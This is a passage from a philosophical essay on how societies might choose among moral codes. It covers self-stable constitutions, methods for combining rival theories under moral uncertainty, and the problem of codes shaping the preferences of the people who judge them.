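Many societies avoid this by having a separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that one such constitution is self-stable in every society: simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the quota. It is stable because no proposal to raise or lower the quota from a simple majority would have everyone's support. However, one person can block any reform. Requiring two-thirds for changes is more flexible but not always stable. In a society of 16 where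 5 people almost never favour change and 11 almost always do, the 11 have enough votes to lower the quota.

California had the opposite arrangement until 2000. School bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% that year. The proposition passed with 53.4% of the vote, less than even the new rule required for a school bond.

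A separate amending rule also leaves open who chose it and how people may change it. Barberà and Jackson mention that one could add a rule for amending the amending rule, and so on. Their model in effect uses the same amending rule at every higher level, which stops the regress by assumption. They can do this because they only want to explain which constitutions last, and they say they are not trying to show which ones are better.

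Their results also depend on giving everyone an equal vote. Suppose that five people decide by simple majority, and that each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of the others. Each of them gets her way 11 times out of 16. Any three of them are a majority, so they could vote to take the vote away from the other two, and each of the three would then get her way 12 times out of 16.

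Gafni (2025) studies changes of this kind in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*. If voters hold these even-handed expectations and indifferent voters may vote for the change, only a dictatorship is sure to survive. For every reasonable rule, however, there are some shared expectations under which people would keep it. Gafni also doubts that a separate amending rule offers much protection, because whoever controls ordinary decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies can make it ineffective.

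### How far this applies to moral codes

Koray's theorem is about voting rules, not ethics. Every voting rule works from the same voters' rankings, which exist before anyone picks a rule, whereas each moral code supplies its own rankings. So the theorem doesn't imply that Liberty or Equality resembles a dictatorship, even though both endorse themselves in the three-code example.

The theorem also concerns rules that pick themselves in every possible situation, while the self-endorsement test uses one set of forecasts. In a single situation, many rules can pass. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters and four options:

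| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

The Borda count elects a, and Condorcet's rule elects b. Plurality elects d, but a run-off between the top two, c and d, elects c. Since each rule leads to a different option, the voters rank the four rules in the same order as the four options, so every rule picks itself. Liberty and Equality are in much the same position. The voters even agree on what the rules should take into account, but they still can't use self-selection to choose a rule.

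The analogy is closest when people want to combine several codes. We could treat each code as a voter that ranks the worlds, and the combining rule as a voting rule. If the codes ranked combining rules only by the worlds those rules led to, Koray's theorem would apply. The only neutral and unanimous rule certain to pick itself would always follow the same code, making it the master code. But this would count against other combining rules only if a good rule must always pick itself, which the success of anti-dictatorships makes hard to believe.

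Codes might not rank combining rules in this way either. Koray and Slinko discuss work by Nicolas Houy, who assumes that people value voting rules for their own sake, so someone might object to a dictatorship even if she would benefit from it. Similarly, supporters of Liberty might refuse to be bound by a vote among codes, even one that Liberty would win.

Koray's rules also use only voters' rankings of the options, so his theorem does not cover combining rules that use the size of the gaps between a code's scores for different worlds.

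## Combining the rankings of several codes under moral uncertainty

If no single code can rank outcomes without begging the question, perhaps all the codes could rank them together. Each code would score every world, and the codes more likely to be correct would get more weight. No code would decide the ranking alone, so supporters of Liberty and Equality would each have to accept some influence from the other code.

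Philosophers have worked out several ways to combine the rankings of different moral codes for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. They call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the problem to seventeenth-century Catholic theologians. Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

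### Candidate codes as judges

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes someone who has a set of options and some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Her options can be acts, plans or anything else that people can choose and assess morally, so adopting a moral code can be one of them. In the three-code example, her options are to adopt Liberty, Welfare or Equality, and the same three codes are the theories she uses to assess those options.

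An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The scores in the three-code table are a special case in which the only reason to adopt a code is the world it leads to. Choiceworthiness can also include other reasons, so a laxer code could score very low under a code that forbids all lies, whatever outcome the laxer code produces.

The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If $p_j$ is the credence in code $j$, and the credences add up to 1, the expected choiceworthiness of adopting code $c$ is

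$$EC(c) = \sum_j p_j \, R_j(f(c))$$

Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and MacAskill and colleagues have defended versions of the view that one should choose the option with the highest expected score across moral theories. Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates it with a lottery winner who wants to give her money away. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that scores a malaria charity at 1,000 and her family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in one that scores the charity at 40 and her family at 60. The charity's expected score is 400 + 24 = 424 and her family's is 4 + 36 = 40, so on this view she should give to the charity. The theory that favours her family is more probable, but the choice matters much less under that theory.

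The method can also select an option that no theory ranks first. The encyclopedia entry defends this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which the uncertainty is about facts. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient drug A, which will partly cure his skin complaint, or one of two other drugs. One of these would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that it isn't the best drug. Similarly, it might be reasonable to adopt Welfare even though the Welfare world doesn't come first in any of the three rows.

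If we give each code equal credence, we can compare the worlds by adding up the columns of the three-code table. The Liberty world gets 34, the Welfare world 28 and the Equality world 16, so this method selects Liberty. But this result means nothing until someone explains why a point in Liberty's row is worth the same as a point in Welfare's.

The credences also need to be justified. A convinced libertarian might have no credence in the other codes, and by the formula she should then adopt Liberty. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives several reasons for being less sure. Centuries of argument have not produced agreement about moral theory, and people in many societies once accepted slavery. Psychologists have also found that people are overconfident. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer to a factual question, the ranges miss it far more than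 10% of the time. These are good reasons to give rival codes some credence, but they don't show how much.

Artificial intelligence researchers sometimes weight each theory by the share of the population that supports it instead, as Szabo and Modgil (2026) do in *Accounting for Context*. This replaces a guess with something we can measure, and it gives the convinced libertarian's opponents a say. But a theory's popularity is different from its probability of being correct, and counting everyone's support equally is itself a moral decision.

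### Following the most probable code

A simpler method, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the most credence:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} R_{j^*}(f(c)), \quad \text{where } j^* = \arg\max_j p_j$$

This is the selection scheme with the most probable code as the master code. If Liberty has 34% credence and the others have 33% each, the scheme selects Liberty. If Welfare has the 34%, the scheme selects Equality, because Welfare's row puts the Equality world first. Edward Gracely defended this method in 1996, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014.

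My Favourite Theory is attractive mainly because it never has to compare one theory's scores with another's. Critics object that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the slightly more probable of two theories scores option A at 5 and option B at 4, while the other scores A at 1 and B at 4. My Favourite Theory picks A, although A seems much worse than B on the other theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that this objection assumes we can say that a gap of 3 on one theory is larger than a gap of 1 on another, which defenders of the method deny.

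A different objection is that the result depends on how we count theories. Suppose you have 40% credence in Liberty and 60% in Equality, the view that gaps between rich and poor matter, but your credence in Equality is split evenly between three versions. Each version has 20%, so Liberty is your favourite theory, even though you think it is probably false. If you count the three versions as one theory, your favourite is Equality. Gustafsson replies that My Favourite Theory can group the versions if there is a good reason to do so. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as an exact weight for the worst off, may deserve the disadvantage of having its credence split.

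We could instead use a rule called My Favourite Option, which chooses the option most likely to be right. With equal credences, the Equality world has a two-thirds chance of being the best, so we would adopt Equality. This avoids the problem of counting theories, but the result depends on how we divide up the options. The rule can also produce a cycle. If three equally probable codes rank worlds in the cyclic pattern that defeats Condorcet's rule, each world is probably worse than one of the others.

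### The exchange rate between codes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires intertheoretic comparisons, which are claims that a difference in value on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. A code's own scores don't provide these. Doubling every score in Liberty's row keeps the worlds in the same order, and the gap between 30 and 16 stays a little smaller than the gap between 16 and 0. A theory's scores therefore have many equivalent versions, and different versions lead to different choices. Makins calls this the Scale Problem.

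To see how much depends on this, multiply Liberty's row by a positive number $k$ and leave the other rows alone. With equal credences, the totals are

| World | Total | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | $30k + 4$ | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Welfare | $16k + 12$ | 28 | 20 | 13.6 |
| Equality | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Liberty ranks first if $k$ is above 4/7 (about 0.57), Equality ranks first if $k$ is below 1/4, and Welfare ranks first in between. So three people could agree on every forecast, accept what every code implies about the three worlds, and give each code the same credence, but still choose three different codes because they disagree about $k$.

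Adding a constant to a row doesn't change the combined ranking, because it raises every world's total by the same amount. Only the multiplier matters, and we can think of it as an exchange rate. Gustafsson compares moral theories to national currencies and says the problem is whether any exchange rate between them is non-arbitrary.

Rankings can't be combined by simply adding the numbers each theory assigns to outcomes. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person. Giving each of a million people one more unit of well-being raises the total by a million but the average by only one. If a unit of total well-being counted the same as a unit of average well-being, average utilitarianism would have almost no influence on most choices.

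Some theories may measure different kinds of things, which Makins calls the Reference Problem. Liberty's points measure freedom from coercion, Welfare's measure how well lives go, and neither code includes a way to convert its points into the other's.

A large enough exchange rate can make an improbable code determine the combined ranking. Suppose we multiply Liberty's row by 100 and split the credence we don't give Liberty equally between Welfare and Equality. Liberty then wins even if we are 99.7% sure that it is false. Makins calls this swamping. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats it as a problem that comes from expected value theory, where tiny probabilities of enormous results can also dominate. But when the results are sums of money or numbers of deaths, we at least know that the improbable one is enormous, whereas the size of Liberty's stakes depends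 on a multiplier that someone had to choose.

If a code prohibits lying absolutely by giving it infinite disvalue, then any credence in that code, however small, rules out lying, unless another code gives the same lie infinite value, in which case the expected choiceworthiness is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to represent absolute prohibitions with finite numbers. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, then no number of lives saved justifies killing someone for certain, but a risk of up to 10% of killing someone may be permissible if it saves enough people. This keeps the sums finite, but we still need to know how 1,000 points on this code compare with points on other codes.

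### Giving each code an equal say

If we can't discover the exchange rates, we could set them so that equally probable codes have equal influence. Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst available option as equally bad. To do this, we rescale each row to run from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{R}_j(x) = \frac{R_j(x) - \min R_j}{\max R_j - \min R_j}$$

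Here $x$ is a world, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores in row $j$. The rows become

| Rescaled scores given by | Liberty world | Welfare world | Equality world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Welfare | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equality | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.73 | 2 |

Equality wins. Liberty's 30-point spread and Welfare's 2-point spread now count for the same.

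Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and Toby Ord developed with Owen Cotton-Barratt, equalises the rows in another way. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. If $\mu_j$ is the mean of row $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the square root of its variance, the normalised score is

$$\tilde{R}_j(x) = \frac{R_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

This uses all the scores in a row, whereas Lockhart's method sets the scale using only the highest and lowest. The totals are −1.38 for the Liberty world, 0.37 for the Welfare world and 1.01 for the Equality world, so the Equality world ranks first again.

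Some codes only put worlds in order, without indicating how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill proposed a version of the Borda count that treats codes as voters. A world's score on a code is the number of worlds that the code ranks below it, minus the number ranked above it. We then multiply by the credence in each code and add up the results:

$$B(x) = \sum_j p_j \,(\text{worlds ranked below } x \text{ by } j \; - \; \text{worlds ranked above } x \text{ by } j)$$

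Without the credences, which are equal, the Liberty world scores 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, the Welfare world scores 0 and the Equality world scores 2.

MacAskill and colleagues think the right method depends on how much information the theories provide, and they recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where we can calculate it. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of method depend on whether we think the rows are comparable. In the three-code table, we should adopt Liberty if the raw scores share a unit and Equality if they don't.

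The agreement among the three equal-say methods is also weaker support for Equality than it seems. Welfare and Equality rank the three worlds in the same order, so when every code has equal influence, their shared ranking outweighs Liberty's by two to one.

We could also care less about the total and more about how badly a world does on any one code. If we choose the world whose lowest rescaled score is highest, we get the Welfare world, which never scores below 0.5, while each of the other worlds scores 0 in at least one row. This rule is extremely cautious, but a milder one can also select the Welfare world. If we take the square root of each rescaled score before adding, so that gains near the bottom of the scale count for more, the Welfare world gets 2.27, the Equality world 2 and the Liberty world 1. As the encyclopedia entry points out, nothing in expected utility theory itself requires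 us to be neutral about risks to choiceworthiness.

### An option that nobody wants

Now suppose someone proposes a fourth code, Ruin, whose world all three codes score at −10. Nobody thinks that Ruin might be correct, so it adds a column to the table but no row. Every judge ranks its world last. Yet if we rescale the rows with Ruin on the list, the winner changes:

| Rescaled scores given by | Liberty world | Welfare world | Equality world | Ruin world |
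|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Welfare | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0 |
| Equality | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.375 | 2.4375 | 2.25 | 0 |

Welfare now wins, and Equality has dropped from first place to third.

This happens because Ruin widens the rows' score ranges by different amounts. Welfare's scores used to run from 4 to 6, so the 2-point gap between the Liberty world and the Equality world filled the whole scale. They now run from −10 to 6, and the same gap fills only an eighth of it. In Liberty's row, the gap between those two worlds has shrunk only to three quarters of the scale. Welfare's lower score for the Liberty world has therefore lost most of its weight, while Liberty's lower score for the Equality world has kept most of its own.

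Variance normalisation has the same effect. With Ruin on the list, the Welfare world again has the highest total, at 1.71, compared with 1.57 for the Liberty world and 1.21 for the Equality world.

Adding Ruin doesn't change the Borda result, because it gives each of the other worlds one more point in every row, but other additions can change it. Suppose that two new worlds come between the Welfare world and the Equality world in Liberty's ranking, and last in the other two rankings. The Equality world is still last in Liberty's ranking, but it now has four worlds above it instead of two. The Welfare world ends up with 6 points, and the Liberty and Equality worlds have 4 each. The Welfare world wins because of the two new worlds, even though nobody would choose them, since all three codes rank them below the Welfare world.

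A result by the economist Eric Maskin still gives the Borda count some support. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), he showed that it is the only voting rule that satisfies a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives together with some other natural conditions. Roughly, the weakened form lets the choice between two options depend on how many others the voters place between them. This suits elections in which the number of candidates in between is some indication of how strongly people feel, but it suits moral codes less well because anyone can invent more candidate codes.

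Ruin shows that, by Welfare's standard, the difference between the Liberty and Equality worlds is small compared with a real disaster. But Welfare's row would have implied this whether or not anyone had proposed adopting Ruin, so it isn't new information that could justify the change of winner.

We could try to avoid this by rescaling each code over all possible options instead of just the ones on the list. Gustafsson explains that this is difficult because there seem to be infinitely many possible options, so most Borda scores would be infinity minus infinity. Total utilitarianism also has no best possible option to set at 1, since any world could be happier. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore propose weighting the possible options by a probability measure when they calculate the variance. Gustafsson agrees with another critic, Marcus Pivato, that they don't justify this measure and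 add it only because their theory needs it.

A society could instead agree on a fixed list of reference worlds and always rescale by those, so that the result would no longer depend on who proposed what. But the choice of list would then set the exchange rate between the codes. One point in Welfare's row is worth 2.5 times as much as one point in Liberty's if Ruin is on the list, and 15 times as much if it isn't.

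### What the codes agree on

We can discard a world without an exchange rate between codes if every code with any credence ranks the same alternative above it. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar idea when they say there is an important consideration against an option that all of a person's theories forbid, if those theories all permit the same alternative.

This rule eliminates Ruin, and if we apply it before rescaling, Equality wins again. It also eliminates the two worlds that changed the Borda result. But it doesn't eliminate every irrelevant addition. Suppose a fourth world scores 17 under Liberty, −10 under Welfare and 1 under Equality. No single world beats it in every row, so the rule doesn't eliminate it. After rescaling, it finishes last with 0.67, but adding it makes Welfare win, by 2.17 to Equality's 2.

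The rule also does not settle the original choice. Liberty's row ranks the three worlds in the reverse order of the other two rows, so no world is better than another on every code. The rule does not eliminate even the Welfare world, which no code ranks first, because Liberty's row puts the Liberty world above it while the other two rows put the Equality world above it.

A single dissenting code is generally enough to keep an option on the list, so the more codes we take seriously, the fewer options we can discard. If we gave even 1% credence to a code that values hardship for its own sake, we might have to keep Ruin.

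Although the rule is modest, methods that avoid comparisons can violate it over a series of choices. In Gustafsson's main example, you are evenly split between two theories and expect to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to, say, 60%, but you don't know which. You will then choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both.

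If you follow your favourite theory, you will choose the bold option whichever theory the argument favours. But if one of the theories is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so on that theory the bold plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the safe plan scores 4. The same calculation works for the other theory, so you have chosen a plan with a lower expected score than the safe one on every theory you have any credence in.

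Rescaling, variance normalisation and the Borda count all lead to the same plan. When there are only two options, each choice becomes a disagreement between two theories, and these methods follow the one that is slightly more probable. You could avoid the bad plan by committing to the safe one in advance. Gustafsson objects that you would then have to ignore new moral evidence or let your choice depend on options you no longer have. He concludes that the method he once defended fails, and that other methods without comparisons fail in the same way. A society that expected to revise its moral code as its opinions changed could have the same problem.

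Maximising expected choiceworthiness normally respects unanimity in a single choice, but Szabo and Modgil show that this depends on keeping each theory's weight the same across options. In their example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of scarce insulin. The robot can predict the result of saving the patient but cannot reliably forecast how many people will need the insulin. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the insulin option than when evaluating the patient option.

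With weights like these, an option can lose to one that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores options *a* and *b* at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 3 and 2. Both rank *a* higher. If the first theory gets a tenth of the weight for *a* and nine tenths for *b*, and the second gets the rest, then *a* scores 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 and *b* scores 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group can reverse when we combine the groups.

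For choosing between moral codes, it does look like a fault. If we subtract 10 from both of the first theory's scores, the theory still prefers *a* by one point, but *a* now wins by 2.7 to −0.7. The result depends on where a theory's scale starts, and for most theories that starting point has no meaning. Unreliable forecasts for some worlds would be better accounted for in $f$.

### Where an exchange rate might come from

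Tarsney proposes basing the comparisons on the content of the theories. Suppose you are certain that welfare has value but not sure whether beauty does. One of your theories counts only welfare, and the other counts both. It seems natural to say that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both theories, which gives them a common unit. In a later paper, *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support such comparisons.

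This could work for Welfare and Equality. If Equality values people's welfare as well as narrow gaps, and one more unit of welfare adds one point when the gaps stay the same, the two rows have a common unit. But if Liberty values only freedom from coercion, it shares nothing with the others that could fix its unit. We would then know how Welfare's points compare with Equality's but still not know $k$, which decides between the three codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem more generally, noting that the approach seems to offer no way to compare utilitarian and Kantian theories, for example.

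Other philosophers, including MacAskill and colleagues, suggest that every moral theory places options on the same scale of choiceworthiness. On this view, Liberty with $k = 1$ and Liberty with $k = 0.5$ are different theories, and we can be uncertain which is correct. But both rank every possible world the same way, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence for one over the other.

In 2020, Jennifer Carr tried to avoid the problem. She suggested that we divide our credence between hypotheses about how valuable each option is, instead of between moral theories. One hypothesis might be that an option is worth 5, and another that it is worth 2. Both use the same unit, so we can calculate the option's expected value without comparing theories.

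In *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) agrees that the calculation works once we have such hypotheses, but asks how we could justify them. He imagines a man who isn't sure whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the views of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The man finds a blog post in which Singer recommends one way of scoring options, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. Even if he sets the theories aside and considers only the scores, he has no reason to believe that a point in one set is worth a point in the other.

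Aboodi thinks the method can work when a person builds both hypotheses herself. His example is a woman torn between two intuitions about animals. If animal suffering hardly matters, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, she scores eating the fish at −6 and avoiding it still at −1, because missing a meal she wants is equally bad either way. With equal credence in each hypothesis, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish. Her scores can be compared across the hypotheses because she kept the same unit in mind throughout.

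As Aboodi notes, she could just as well call her two hypotheses theories, so her solution doesn't depend on leaving theories out. It is also of limited use to a divided society. One person who is unsure how much gaps matter might construct Welfare's and Equality's rows from a common unit. But if libertarians write Liberty's row and egalitarians write Equality's, they are in the same position as the man with the blog post and the manuscript.

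Makins replaces the theories' scores with the chooser's own desires. Instead of asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, she asks herself how much she would want that option if the theory were true. If $d(c \mid j)$ is how much she would want to adopt code $c$ supposing that code $j$ is correct, she maximises

$$ED(c) = \sum_j p_j \, d(c \mid j)$$

All these desires belong to one person, so they can share a scale. She can also include codes that have no scores, such as the Ten Commandments, by imagining that a commandment is correct and asking what she would want then. An improbable code can't outweigh the others unless she would care enormously about it if it were correct.

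Some philosophers doubt that we can compare desires across different suppositions. Makins points out that we compare beliefs this way, as when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. This seems a fair reply, and the proposal probably describes how many people decide.

But it solves the problem by making the chooser's desires the standard. A wealthy man might admit that Equality might be correct but hardly care if it were. His desires would give Equality's row a tiny exchange rate, and he would adopt a code that suits him. Makins accepts that such a man may be open to moral criticism and says only that he is not irrational. That may be right, but a poorer man with the same credences could reach the opposite conclusion by the same method, and the method would not help the two choose a code together.

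### Whether the combining rule is a master code

A defender of these methods can say that none of them is a moral code. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the norms for acting under moral uncertainty from ordinary moral norms. They call one option more "appropriate" than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. Tarsney also treats the requirement to weigh rival theories as a requirement of rationality, which he thinks derives from a person's beliefs about how valuable her options are. On this view, a combining rule is neutral between Liberty and Equality, just as a rule for averaging weather forecasts is neutral about whether it will rain.

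Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject this approach, arguing that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Weatherson thinks that someone who adjusts her behaviour to her moral credences cares about doing right as such, when she should care about things like other people's suffering. If they are correct, a society should use the correct outcome ranking instead of combining several. This doesn't help people who disagree about which ranking is correct, and they can reasonably want some way of deciding in the meantime.

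The appeal to rationality is most convincing for the rule that discards a world when every code prefers the same alternative, because someone who broke that rule would choose a world she was certain was worse. The appeal is also fairly convincing for the idea that more probable codes should get more weight.

It is much less convincing for the choices that decide the three-code example. A person who sets $k$ at 0.5 and one who sets it at 1 may be equally rational, but one will adopt Welfare and the other Liberty. The same is true of someone who adds the rescaled scores and someone who looks at the lowest. How much we should give up to avoid a serious risk of wronging people is at least partly a moral question, and codes can disagree about it. Averaging weather forecasts is easier because they all predict rain in the same units and we can check later which ones were accurate.

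Unlike a code such as Welfare, a combining rule doesn't specify whether freedom or comfort makes a world good, and it gives every code some chance to affect the result. But together with the credences and exchange rates, it produces the ranking used to choose between the candidate codes, and it isn't itself tested against them. By that definition it is still a master code, though a more accommodating one. People can also be uncertain about which combining rule to use, which leaves them with the same kind of choice.

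## When a code shapes the people who judge it

Makins's method for combining codes depended on how much the chooser would want each option. But people get many of their wants from the moral code they grew up with. If a society adopts a new code, the people raised under it may not want the same things as the people who chose it. This makes it hard to rank outcomes by how much people like them, because changing the code changes both the outcome and the people judging it.

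Suppose the founders of a new society have to choose between two codes. Contentment requires people to be satisfied with what they have, and Striving requires them to keep improving themselves and their society. Everyone accepts the forecasts, including how much three groups would like each world:

| Scores given by | Contentment world | Striving world |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 5 | 7 |
| People raised under Contentment | 9 | 3 |
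| People raised under Striving | 4 | 7 |

If the founders go by their own scores, they choose Striving, and people raised under Striving will agree with them by 7 to 4. But if the founders had chosen Contentment, people raised under it would have approved of that choice too, by 9 to 3.

The founders could instead ask how satisfied each population would be with the world it lives in. They would then compare the 9 that people raised under Contentment give their world with the 7 that people raised under Striving give theirs, and choose Contentment. If $L_g(x)$ is how much group $g$ likes world $x$, and $L_c$ stands for the people raised under code $c$, the two methods are

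$$\arg\max_{c} L_{\text{founders}}(f(c)) \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_{c} L_c(f(c))$$

Adding up the scores doesn't avoid the problem, because the founders have to decide whom to include. If the three groups are the same size and all of them count, Contentment wins by 18 to 17. But the people raised under the rejected code will never exist, and if the founders leave them out, each code gets 14. All these methods use the same forecasts and differ only in whose scores they count.

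Comparing 9 with 7 also assumes that a point means the same to both populations, which raises the exchange-rate problem again. People who learn from childhood to be grateful may give higher scores for the same feeling.

### Judging institutions by the preferences they create

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and evaluate a policy by how well it satisfies them. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, compares this to Thomas Hobbes imagining men springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown. Preferences are "endogenous" when they arise from the arrangements economists are studying. Bowles argues that if institutions affect what people want, nobody can coherently evaluate an institution while ignoring that effect.

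Some of Bowles's evidence comes from child-rearing. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that the way a society got its food was a good predictor of whether it raised children to comply or to assert themselves. Other studies found that hunter-gatherers encouraged independence, that more stratified farming societies encouraged obedience, and that adults in each had the trait their society encouraged. In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes to subjects that nobody had mentioned, including family life. Bowles admits that little of the evidence would convince a determined sceptic, but he thinks the overall case is strong.

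He also distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in behaviour. A man who works hard only because idlers go hungry may stop when food becomes plentiful, but one who has come to value hard work will carry that value into new situations.

Bowles writes about markets and other economic institutions, but the problem is at least as serious for moral codes. People who have internalised a code, in Hooker's sense, think its attitudes are justified, so some approval from later generations is part of what it means for a society to adopt a code successfully. This approval shows that the teaching worked, as it would for a bad code.

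Bowles treats how people acquire their preferences as a public matter, because one person's preferences can benefit others, as norms of generosity do, or harm them, as a taste for smoking does. He also thinks that harmful norms, such as blood revenge, can last a long time. That seems right, but someone raised to care more about honour than safety might not agree that blood revenge is harmful. Bowles recognises that economists who evaluate preferences will have to confront the liberal reluctance to rank some people's ends above others', and he leaves that task to them.

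### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. If we judge outcomes only by whether people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

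Elster adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them. In the example, each population would give its own world the highest possible score, so we could not choose a code by comparing their satisfaction.

This gives the founders a reason to distrust the 9. A woman in the Contentment world might have longed to study the stars, had no chance to, and persuaded herself that astronomy was dull. Her satisfaction looks like the fox's. Her neighbour might have grown up without any such ambition and enjoy a quiet life. Elster's idea may not apply to him, because it is narrower than the claim that upbringing shapes people. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster means an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something one can't have.

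If most people in the Contentment world are like the woman, the founders may be right to discount their scores. If the founders took more than 2 points off the 9, they would choose Striving. But if most people there are like her neighbour, the founders could object only that his upbringing gave him his tastes, which is equally true of people raised under Striving and probably of the founders themselves. Discounting every preference that came from an upbringing would leave hardly any scores to use.

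### Being glad afterwards

The founders shouldn't be reassured by the thought that later generations will be glad of their choice. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) shows why with the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove the risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. She should obviously still wait, because she would be just as glad of a child conceived later, and she now prefers to have a child without the illness.

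Pettigrew's other criticism is that "I'll be glad I did it" compares the wrong things. Suppose a cafeteria offers two menus. The first is lemon sorbet with a pill that makes you love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second is chocolate ice cream with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less. Either pill makes you prefer chocolate to sorbet, so you will wish you had the other dessert if you choose the first menu and be glad you don't if you choose the second. But the first menu is clearly better, because you will love what you eat.

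Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, defends a similar view about whole lives. In one of his cases, a person who leads the first of two lives scores it at 0 and the second at −2. If she leads the second, she scores the first at 8 and the second at 6. She would prefer the first life whichever she led, but she would be indifferent to the first while living it and would like the second while living it. Bykvist argues that how good a life is for her depends on how she feels about it when she leads it, not on how she would have felt about it while leading another life.

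For the two codes, this supports comparing the 9 with the 7. The low score that people raised under Striving give the Contentment world would not matter, since they would never live there. But Bykvist is discussing what makes a life good for the person who leads it. The founders also have to decide whether a world is better simply because its inhabitants like their lives more. Supporters of Striving may think that discoveries and works of art matter too, even if people would be happier without making them.

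Pettigrew thinks that looking only at later satisfaction makes it too easy to abandon our values. If we would change them whenever new ones were easier to satisfy, it is hard to see in what sense we held them.

### The Russian nobleman

One person can face the same conflict over time. Fullhart discusses a version of a case from Parfit in which a 20-year-old left-winger knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a binding contract now that will give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. He ranks the possible combinations like this:

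| Combination | Rank at 20 | Rank at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Give only to the left | 1 | 4 |
| Give to neither | 2 | 2 |
| Give to both | 3 | 3 |
| Give only to the right | 4 | 1 |

Judged by his values at the time, he does better to sign at 20, whatever he does later, and to give to the right at 60, whatever he did earlier. If he acts on those values both times, he gives to both sides and the donations cancel out. At both ages, he would have preferred to give nothing.

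Fullhart thinks that this result alone doesn't justify rejecting the theory that people should act on their present aims, as he argued about the two prisoners. Even if he is right, the theory only identifies what the man should do at each age and gives no reason to prefer one age's ranking to the other's. At both ages he ranks keeping the money above giving it to both sides, so he could decide to keep it without deciding which politics is correct. Founders who expected their descendants' values to change could similarly agree not to spend a fortune entrenching a code that later generations would spend another fortune removing, but they would still have to choose a code.

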